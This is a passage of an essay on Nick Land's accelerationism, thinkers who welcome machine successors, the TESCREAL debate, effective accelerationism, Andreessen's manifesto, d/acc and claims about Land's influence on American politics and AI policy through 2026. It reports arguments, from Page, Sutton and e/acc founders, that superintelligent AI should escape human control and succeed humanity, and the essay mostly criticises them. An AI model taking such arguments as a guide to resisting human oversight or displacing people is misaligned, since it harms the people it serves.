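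The argument against speciesism supports protecting people as much as pigs. If machines turn out to have feelings, avoiding speciesism means giving their interests the same weight as ours, not disregarding ours. Someone can want eight billion people to go on living without thinking that human DNA is special, because each of those people wants to keep living.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams went further and defended partiality itself. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003, he imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought that anyone who sided with the aliens for that reason would have misunderstood what ethics is for, and that the sensible question to ask such a person is "Which side are you on?" Parents similarly favor their own children without believing that other children are worth less.

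Partiality has limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter, but he may not take another child's kidney for her. If conscious machines existed, loyalty to humanity would justify refusing to hand the world over to them, which is all that most of Land's opponents want, but it would not entitle people to torture the machines or work them to death.

The last premise of Land's argument is probably the weakest. Intelligence could grow without people disappearing, since the universe has plenty of room. Less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, so a machine civilisation could leave us our planet and still use almost all of that light.

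Yudkowsky discussed this figure in 2024 and warned that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not leave us even that much, just as a billionaire does not give 77 dollars to everyone who asks. Land also expects competition to use up whatever it can reach, so the two make much the same prediction about an uncontrolled superintelligence. But predicting that machines will not share is no reason to think it would be better if they didn't.

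### People who welcome machine heirs

Several well-known technologists accept, as Land does, that machines may replace people. They show that a person can share his hopes for machines without sharing his politics.

Hans Moravec, whose work on robots Land admired, called intelligent machines our "mind children". In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected them to spread into space while taxes on robot companies supported a comfortable retirement for people on Earth. This future is far gentler than the one in "Meltdown", but Moravec could sound much colder. In the 1990s, he told the critic Mark Dery that it didn't matter what people did, because they would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and compared them to extinct dinosaurs. *The Extropian Creed* quotes Moravec as saying that he would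 draw a parallel between failed reptiles and people at the bottom of society, after Dery said he would not.

Moravec shares Land's view that history belongs to the survivors, and some of Land's contempt for those who lose. He doesn't think capitalism is itself the new intelligence, and he has no plan to replace democracy. He also thinks of machines as children, which gives him a reason to care what they are like.

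De Garis shares Land's awe of superintelligence but not his belief that politics can do nothing about it. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that humanity will split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He thinks the dispute could end in a war that kills billions. De Garis sided with the Cosmists but admitted that the prospect horrified him. He expects people to decide the outcome, by argument or by force. He also takes the Terrans' motives seriously, whereas Land sees resistance like theirs only as something that slows the process.

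Richard Sutton comes closest to Land's reasoning. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and not resist it. In 2025 he gave the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

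Land could have written the first and last steps of Sutton's argument. The first describes the present accurately, but countries have sometimes agreed on limits without a world government. The last is doubtful as a general rule, because intelligence does not reliably bring people political power; few physicists, for example, run countries. It may hold when the gap is as wide as that between people and chimpanzees, though that depends on the machines' goals. Sutton also defends decentralised cooperation, and told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which would mean succession is not inevitable, because people could refuse it.

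The evidence for including Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is secondhand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in California in 2015. Page maintained that digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people let it be free. When Musk worried about humanity, Page called him a "speciesist". In Tegmark's account, Page shares Land's opposition to keeping machines under control but expects a good outcome, which Land's position does not require.

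Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur, has the most carefully qualified position. He wants people to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep discovering new kinds of value. He accepts that humanity may eventually disappear. But he thinks a race between companies is likely to produce an unworthy successor, so he wants governments to coordinate to slow it down until people understand what they are building.

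Faggella can accept nearly all of the case for a universe without people and still oppose Land politically. Land trusts competition to choose the successor. That trust is misplaced if it matters whether the successor is conscious, because customers and investors pay for useful work and cannot check whether the system doing it experiences anything.

Calling these machines our heirs also makes the prospect sound too comfortable. Parents do not normally die because their children are born, and children inherit what their parents leave when they no longer need it. The Palladium writer prefers people he calls "honest extinctionists", who admit that the machines would replace us and say we may as well hurry. They are more candid, but that does not make the replacement a good idea.

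### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics think distinctions like these matter less than what the groups have in common. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superintelligence fairly soon. "Rationalism" here means the community around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists think our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations.

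Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system that has a definite job, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They then ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and answer that the goal comes from a set of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

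*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's evidence. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Proponents of the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to control who had children. Proponents of the second, which began in the 1990s, hope to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and related technology. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven TESCREAL movements belong to this second wave, share many members, expect either paradise or catastrophe, and are preoccupied with IQ. They add that talk of human extinction lets AI companies pose as guardians of humanity while escaping responsibility for the harm they do now.

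Some of this criticism is well founded. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and called the message disgusting. Moravec's remark about failed reptiles also supports the charge that some of these circles treated poor people with contempt.

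The argument from ancestry is weaker. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century in the name of eugenics, while Baily and colleagues want people to make their own choices. Critics can fairly worry that parents who choose embryos one by one will produce a new kind of hereditary class, but that argument is about consequences and would be just as good if Huxley had never joined the society. One defender makes the same mistake about the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about false paradises to Christian theology of the early and mid-twentieth century, but religious origins wouldn't make their criticism wrong.

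Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is the best reply from inside the movements. It grants that the acronym is useful to an outsider. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant, who would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat the assumptions behind a debate as a creed that everyone in it accepts. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

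James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" and returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They object that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each of these movements. Hughes's own democratic transhumanism is a clear example.

Torres has a stronger point about longtermism. A longtermist may think that the worst thing about human extinction is that trillions of future people would never live. If those people could be digital, and if only the total amount of happiness matters, it is hard to explain why eight billion living people should not be replaced by a trillion happier machines. Brennan answers that effective altruists distrust such conclusions, spread their money over several causes and regard human reasoning as too fallible to justify atrocities. This describes how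 most of them behave, but it doesn't solve the problem in the theory, since a longtermist who rules out killing or displacing people for the sake of the total no longer believes that only the total matters.

Brennan also attacks Torres for having called for an end to technological innovation. This is much less relevant to the paper, in which Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

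The TESCREAL thesis does little to explain Land. None of the acronym's letters stands for his views, and he doesn't promise a paradise. The charges about eugenics and IQ fit him better than they fit most of the people the acronym covers. Those people include Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades trying to prevent the outcome Land wants. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers use the acronym to question the legitimacy of all work on controlling superintelligence. If they discredited that work without stopping AI companies, they would help Land's cause.

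Gebru and Torres's thesis partly explains the race to build AGI. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference on the singularity organised by Yudkowsky's institute. A foundation close to effective altruism gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The ideologies that Gebru and Torres describe therefore helped to start the race. But Microsoft later committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, more than 400 times as much, and a company can want a share of the profits without believing in a posthuman paradise. Land's account of competition explains Microsoft's investment better than Gebru and Torres's account of ideology does.

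## Effective accelerationism and influence in Silicon Valley

Some of the people racing to build AGI adopted effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a philosophy that openly borrows from Land. It takes its name from effective altruism, which it set out to mock. By the end of 2023, well-known investors had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Land has since become more famous than he was at Warwick, and journalists now often credit him with shaping the technology industry, and sometimes the American government.

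Beff Jezos, whose name plays on that of Amazon's founder, announced the movement in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and that several readers asked what it was. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the chip company Extropic. Verdon had described the movement's beginnings in an online conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said he and bayeslord had met in Twitter's audio chat rooms, where people talked about the meaning of life, and bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

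### The physics

In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted the movement's fullest early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England, who suggested in the 2010s that matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, may tend to arrange itself to absorb more of it. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, waste heat). Living things do this better than rocks, and intelligent animals can find energy that plants can't reach. Companies and states, which Jezos and bayeslord call "meta-organisms", do it on a larger scale still. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because it keeps moving resources to the meta-organisms that make the best use of them.

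On this view, a civilisation makes progress by using more energy. Verdon calls this climbing the "Kardashev gradient", after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by the power they use. On a later version of the scale, a civilisation reaches the first level at 10^16 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and would need 500 times as much to reach that level. At 2 per cent growth a year, this would take a little over 300 years.

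Energy use is a reasonable sign of prosperity when comparing a poor country with a rich one, but it is a poor definition of progress. A household that replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs gets the same light using about a fifth of the electricity, which would count as a decline under this definition.

Jezos and bayeslord want markets to steer progress. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose every company in one economy grows by 5 per cent a year, while in another economy half the companies grow by 10 per cent and half don't grow at all. Both economies start with average growth of 5 per cent. After ten years the fast companies make up 72 per cent of the second economy, and its average growth has risen to 7.2 per cent. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress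 by making companies more alike.

This is a good argument for letting many companies try different things, provided that a company's failure harms only itself. If one laboratory's mistake could kill the customers and employees of all the others, variety would also raise the chance that somebody makes that mistake. Fisher's "fitness" means only success at growing, so a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river counts as fitter than its neighbours.

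In an argument that resembles Berger's, they also say that regulators' interventions will miss their targets, because officials see only part of a chaotic system and use models simple enough for people to understand. They add that a corrupt or mistaken person at the top can spoil everything below. Central planners did fail for much the same reasons, but most regulation is much less ambitious. An aviation authority doesn't need a model of the whole economy to ground an aircraft with a cracked wing.

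### From a tendency to a duty

Even the physical claim goes further than the theorem behind it. In a simple form, the theorem compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(S/k)

Here *S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is a constant of nature. When a glass falls and shatters, *S* is enormous compared with *k*, so nobody sees the pieces jump back together. But the theorem can't be used to compare the odds of the glass shattering with the odds of somebody catching it. Nor can it be used to compare the odds of a future with ten times as many data centres with those of a future with fewer, because neither future is the reverse of the other.

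Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into its supposed bias towards whatever uses up the most energy. Even if this bias exists, the Sun would be far ahead of us if the goal were to produce entropy, since it gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. They avoid this conclusion by saying that civilisation should turn energy into "utility". That goal is much more sensible, but it comes from people's opinions about what is useful, because physics doesn't define utility.

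One reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who can treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. The doctor spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. That explanation could be accurate and still not be a reason to let her die.

A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports telling effective accelerationists that they commit the naturalistic fallacy by inferring what people should do from what the universe does. They didn't defend the inference, but answered that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. The contributor found this oddly defeatist for a movement that presents itself as brave.

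The answer also fails on its own terms. The second law of thermodynamics constrains total entropy, which leaves people a great deal of choice about what happens in any one place. A refrigerator, for example, obeys the law and still keeps milk cold. If the law did settle the matter, e/acc would have the problem that Stammler found in Marxism, because nobody would need to start a movement to bring about something inevitable.

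A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that e/acc claims to describe the natural order but treats altruists and officials as unnatural. Jezos and bayeslord count states among the meta-organisms that evolution has produced. If they are right, states presumably evolved the habit of making rules because it helped them survive, so regulators seem to be part of the natural order too.

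### What e/acc keeps and what it drops

Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They also adopt his term "technocapital singularity", which they describe as the limit of the process they want to speed up. In an aside, they express excitement about "network states", online communities that acquire territory and compete for members, which would work much like Yarvin's patchwork.

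Most followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc) leave out Nick Land's writing on race, his attack on equality and most of his gloom. Land imagines machines inheriting a world that was never for us, while most e/acc followers expect AI to cure diseases and make them rich. In *Effective Accelerationism*, XG (2023) dismisses the movement as "rubbish" and calls it a rebranding of neoliberal optimism about markets. XG, who writes the Xenogothic blog, has spent years defending older kinds of accelerationism and is hardly neutral, but the description fits most of what e/acc's supporters post.

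The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) write that, unlike transhumanism, it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that some members, Verdon included, consider themselves post-humanists. They think consciousness will have to move into a non-biological medium to reach the stars, and that people will one day regard loyalty to the human form as we now regard the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. These views are close to Moravec's and Sutton's, and closer to Land's than the movement's cheerful tone suggests.

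Jezos and bayeslord aren't worried that humanity's heirs might be "zombies", clever machines that feel nothing. They say such machines would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones, but give no evidence for this. Bostrom argues that competition might eliminate feeling as a waste of computing time, which seems at least as plausible.

A defender in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* objects that critics smear the movement when they say it would accept an AI that kills everyone. The defender says Verdon doesn't expect that to happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is a weak argument, since bad outcomes often happen. The defender's better argument is that the real disagreement is about "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". Companies that sell dangerous or useless machines lose their customers, so competition should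 produce machines that do what people want. This has worked well for cars and telephones, but it depends on customers being able to tell what they are buying and on people remaining the ones who pay.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-wrote the first widely used web browser and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms. In October 2023 he gave e/acc its most prominent endorsement in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine", but the machine he describes bears little resemblance to Land's. It raises wages, lowers prices and lets the population grow to 50 billion. Andreessen writes that we "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", although Land thinks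 that nobody can propel it deliberately.

His politics also differ from Land's. He wants strong liberal democracies, says that markets pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and insists that technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion". He lists authoritarianism among his enemies. He also lists "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", which he calls names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation.

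Andreessen's confidence that the machine will go on serving people rests largely on comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade, even if one is better at making everything, if each concentrates on the goods it gives up least to make. Andreessen concludes that in a free market there will be plenty of jobs "regardless of the level of technology". But Ricardo assumed that each country had a fixed number of workers. If companies can keep building machines that do an hour's work for $1, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 for that hour. People could still find work but be unable to live on the wages. Andreessen needs another reason to think wages will rise, and without one his view comes closer to Land's forecast.

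Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down leads to deaths, and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing "is a form of murder". Delay could certainly lead to deaths. Suppose AI would save a million people a year, and a one-year pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. On average, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller than that can reasonably oppose the pause, but Andreessen doesn't estimate the danger.

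Andreessen also does not calculate what his energy goal would require. He wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, so a thousand times that for today's population would be about 8 × 10^16 watts, nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, so using that much on the ground would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Most of it would have to be used in space, where Andreessen hopes people will settle.

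The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", whom Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. They include Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, but not Yarvin. Another is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919, and Andreessen adapts a passage of his about beauty and struggle. The list also includes Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol, Bertrand Russell, the left-of-centre economist Brad DeLong and John Galt, a character in a novel. Andreessen had evidently come across Land and liked a phrase of his, but Land's inclusion doesn't show broad agreement, since nobody could agree with all 56.

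### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto a month later with a proposal he called d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin likes technology as much as Andreessen does but thinks it matters which technologies come first. He would speed up those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a day of talks in Bangkok on subjects from biological defence to "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out together what is true.

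His case against undirected acceleration is partly mathematical. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, he says that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between their owners stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. The growth equation used earlier for the intelligence explosion shows how strong this effect is. Suppose one company starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1, and *c* is again 0.1. If *p* is 1, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. If *p* is 1.5, it is 51 per cent ahead after 15 years and about 200 times as capable after 19.

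E/acc's founders count on competition among many companies to keep AI safe, but the acceleration they hope for could end that competition. They might reply that ideas leak and rivals copy them. This does limit a leader's advantage, but a leader that is far enough ahead can keep its ideas to itself.

D/acc has its own difficulty because many technologies help attackers and defenders equally. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it first. Buterin can still favour technologies that clearly help defenders more, such as air filters.

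a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents the two men's 2026 podcast debate as a contest between pushing AI forward as fast as possible and accelerating more carefully. They talked for over an hour and a half about thermodynamics, open hardware, artificial life and whether anyone should slow AI down. Andreessen's firm rebroadcast the debate on its main show that April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026).

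### Where e/acc went

By then few people were calling themselves e/acc. *The slow death of the accelerationist* puts the movement's peak in the summer of 2024 and says that Twitter and technology podcasts now hardly mention it. AI progressed faster than almost anyone had hoped, but believing in it no longer set people apart once everyone used it at work. Students who had been excited by each new model began to worry about finding a job.

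The commenter who asked about regulators has a simpler explanation, that e/acc faded because it won. On this account, it was little more than a demand for an unregulated technology industry, and that demand was largely met after Trump's victory in 2024. The two explanations are similar, and both may be true. Verdon was still debating "doomers" and calling for acceleration in 2026, when he recorded a long interview for a documentary, released as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

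### Land's revival

Land became famous as e/acc faded. Around the start of October 2025, the writer Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson, one of America's most popular conservative broadcasters, that many people in the AI industry were trying to summon demons and that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". Carlson looked bewildered as he studied one of the CCRU's number diagrams. *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism* (Muhammad, 2025) discussed the episode by 6 October. Six days later a16z released a podcast, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?", with a segment on him. According to Spike Art Magazine, long articles also appeared in the *Financial Times* and in *Tablet*, which called him the most important name in Silicon Valley that readers had never heard of.

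In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land says he has "no idea" how much influence he has in the tech industry and is not in regular contact with anyone there. Flynn and Carlson imagine that he had a strange idea which then spread to Silicon Valley. He thinks the idea came from the future that Silicon Valley is building, which repeats his claim about an invasion from the future. That claim can't be used to measure his influence, because it would fit equally well whether or not engineers had read him.

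Land was more sober about politics. The American right had come to power by winning an election, the method he had spent years dismissing. Compact points out that the White House now contained religious conservatives, nationalists and technology investors, much like the three currents he had once described. Land said that since Trump's return he had been in "back to the drawing board mode" and that he could claim no "prophetic vindication". He told Sobchak that Trump was "the sovereign as show", a performance that left the bureaucracy, the law and the media unchanged.

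The revival reached its height in February 2026 at a party in San Francisco hosted by Wolf Tivy, the founder of *Palladium*. The invitation called it a "Nick Land Acknowledgement", a joke about the statements that progressive institutions make about indigenous land. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes the evening. Guests told its reporter that the mansion belonged to David Holz, the head of the image-generation company Midjourney. The musician Grimes attended, as did Max Novendstern, who founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Sam Altman of OpenAI.

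Land answered questions for about an hour on Calvinism, simulated worlds and the inevitability of death. Tivy then brought out Yarvin, whom Land had never met. Somebody asked whether they still believed that "Cthulhu always swims left", a neoreactionary saying meaning that societies always grow more progressive. Land said no, and added that he had never made that claim. Yarvin said it was mostly true, then discussed the Red Guards and the fall of the Roman Republic until the audience took out their phones.

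The last question was how the Dark Enlightenment had changed. Yarvin said that both left and right had lost their picture of the future, which left room for more radical ideas. Land said that Yarvin's old model of government was still "completely unsurpassed" and that he would love to see the world "shattered into a patchwork of microstates", though he didn't think anyone was seeing that in the short term.

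Justin Murphy, a podcaster who helped bring Yarvin back into public view in 2020, told the reporter outside that the night "probably marks the end of the 'dissident' right". He meant this as good news. "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!" he said, adding that he couldn't see what was left to do. Land, however, had just told the same audience that the political change he most wanted was nowhere in sight. *The New Yorker* also covered the subject that month.

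### Money and acquaintance

The case for a strong influence is roughly the one Gil Durán makes in his book *The Nerd Reich*. Guerrero (2026), who interviewed him, says that Durán traces a line from obscure philosophers to Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Such a line can consist of payments, quotations, friendships or decisions, each of which proves something different.

Investors have funded Yarvin, but little of the money went to his politics. Founders Fund and a16z put about $1.1 million into his software company, Tlon, a small sum for firms that manage billions. Investors have put more money into the idea of exit. Thiel and Andreessen both backed Pronomos Capital, a fund run by Patri Friedman that invests in new semi-independent cities, including Próspera in Honduras. Próspera, which has its own regulations, is probably the closest anyone has come to building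 a patchwork state. But it also owes a lot to the economist Paul Romer, another of Andreessen's patron saints, who proposed such "charter cities" in 2009 as a way to help poor countries. No comparable investment in Land's projects has come to light. Prospect noted in 2017 that he lacked Yarvin's access to powerful people.

The largest political donations had more ordinary aims. Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Since August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have been among the main backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million and supports candidates who oppose strict state laws on AI. A firm with billions invested in AI companies would want such candidates to win regardless of its founders' philosophical views.

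People with money and power know these writers and enjoy their company. Andreessen talked with the founders of e/acc seven months before he published his manifesto. Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the defence software company Palantir with Thiel, interviewed Verdon and called e/acc the "antidote" to gloomy science fiction. DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes the movement's coming-out party in 2023, where Grimes played records beneath a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". The physicist and start-up founder Steve Hsu visited Land in Shanghai and discussed the meeting in Manifold's *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*. These contacts don't establish influence, because rich people have often enjoyed the company of artists and mystics without running their businesses any differently.

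The ideas may appeal to them because they are flattering. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) argues that Thiel, Musk and Andreessen believe they have superior judgement, and resent a society that rewards it in business but punishes it in politics. A man who already thinks this would welcome a theory that democracy holds back the able. The theory may give him better arguments and more confidence, though that is a smaller influence than changing his mind. *Effective obfuscation*, in Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, similarly describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses.

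### Vance and the Department of Government Efficiency

The best evidence of influence on a politician comes from Vance. In a 2021 podcast he mentioned Yarvin by name while discussing how to take power away from the left. His advice to Trump, if re-elected, was recognisably Yarvin's programme: "fire every single midlevel bureaucrat", replace them with loyal people, and defy the courts if they objected.

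JD Vance's support for AI differs from Nick Land's accelerationism. In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, a view e/acc shares. He also promised that AI would never replace human beings. A month later, at an a16z conference, he argued that populists and technology investors wanted the same thing, because better machines would make American workers more productive.

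The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) is the strongest candidate for a policy that came from neoreaction. In 2012 Yarvin proposed a programme he called RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees". Trump created DOGE on the first day of his second term, and Musk used it to close agencies and press officials to resign. The federal civilian workforce fell by roughly a tenth in 2025. That May, an unnamed adviser to DOGE told the *Washington Post* it was "an open secret" that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin.

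That is worth taking seriously, but it comes from one anonymous person, and people don't act on everything they read. What DOGE did also has a more direct source in how Musk ran Twitter. The government's email offering officials a paid exit had the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had used in November 2022 when he told Twitter's staff to work harder or leave. Republicans had wanted a smaller civil service for decades, and in 2020 Trump had already signed an order to make many officials easier to dismiss.

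DOGE also disappointed Yarvin, who criticised it within months. He had wanted to replace the whole system of government, but DOGE left Congress, the courts and elections in place. Federal spending still rose in the 2025 financial year, and by November 2025 DOGE no longer existed as a separate body. Yarvin's writing may well have made some young officials bolder. He has said that his ideas reach Washington mainly through staff who spend a lot of time online, and even Thiel has doubted that those ideas would work.

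### AI policy in 2026

If Land or e/acc had captured American policy, it should show most clearly in how the government treats AI. Some of the record looks that way. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

Yet about six weeks earlier, Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The accord is voluntary, but six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* of December 2026. Andreessen's manifesto names "trust and safety" and "risk management" as enemies, so a government that followed it would be unlikely to ask companies for more of both.

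American governments have also long relied on voluntary promises from industry. In 1997 the Clinton administration recommended that industry regulate itself on the internet wherever possible. In July 2023 President Biden, whose officials were e/acc's main targets of criticism, obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Anyone who attributes the 2026 accord to Land's influence has to explain why two Democratic presidents he did not influence chose similar methods.

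Commercial interest explains more of the industry's opposition to regulation than accelerationist ideology does. A company that expects a new model to earn $20 billion a year loses about $10 billion if a licensing rule delays it by six months, which is reason enough to oppose the rule. The two motives lead to different positions when regulation would hurt a competitor, because a sincere accelerationist would welcome a cheaper model from a rival. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. In Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), the legal scholar Zheng Ge says that a strategy executive at OpenAI recommended creating plenty of regulatory risk around Chinese open models so that American businesses would avoid them. More than 70 companies that wanted cheap AI signed a letter against a ban.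 Each side's position followed fairly closely from how it makes its money.

Zheng nevertheless thinks that accelerationism, the Dark Enlightenment and effective altruism share an underlying belief that technology advances by itself and democratic discussion only gets in the way. That may describe a mood in the industry, but it doesn't fit effective altruists who have spent years asking legislatures to regulate AI.

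Some of Trump's supporters have also resisted the accelerationists. In a conversation recorded for the NonZero Newsletter (2025), Joe Allen, a regular on Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, made a conservative case for regulating AI. The accelerationists did not control the Republican Party, as a Senate vote a few weeks earlier had made clear. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, even though the industry had lobbied hard for the ban.

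Rivalry with China accounts for much of what remains. Trump said in early November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* Land expects rivalry between states to defeat caution, so he can fairly say that events are following his forecast, but a forecast can come true without influencing anyone. Neither Trump nor President Xi was trying to free AI from human control. The two discussed "joint guardrails" that month, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and China's account of the talks said that AI must stay under human control.
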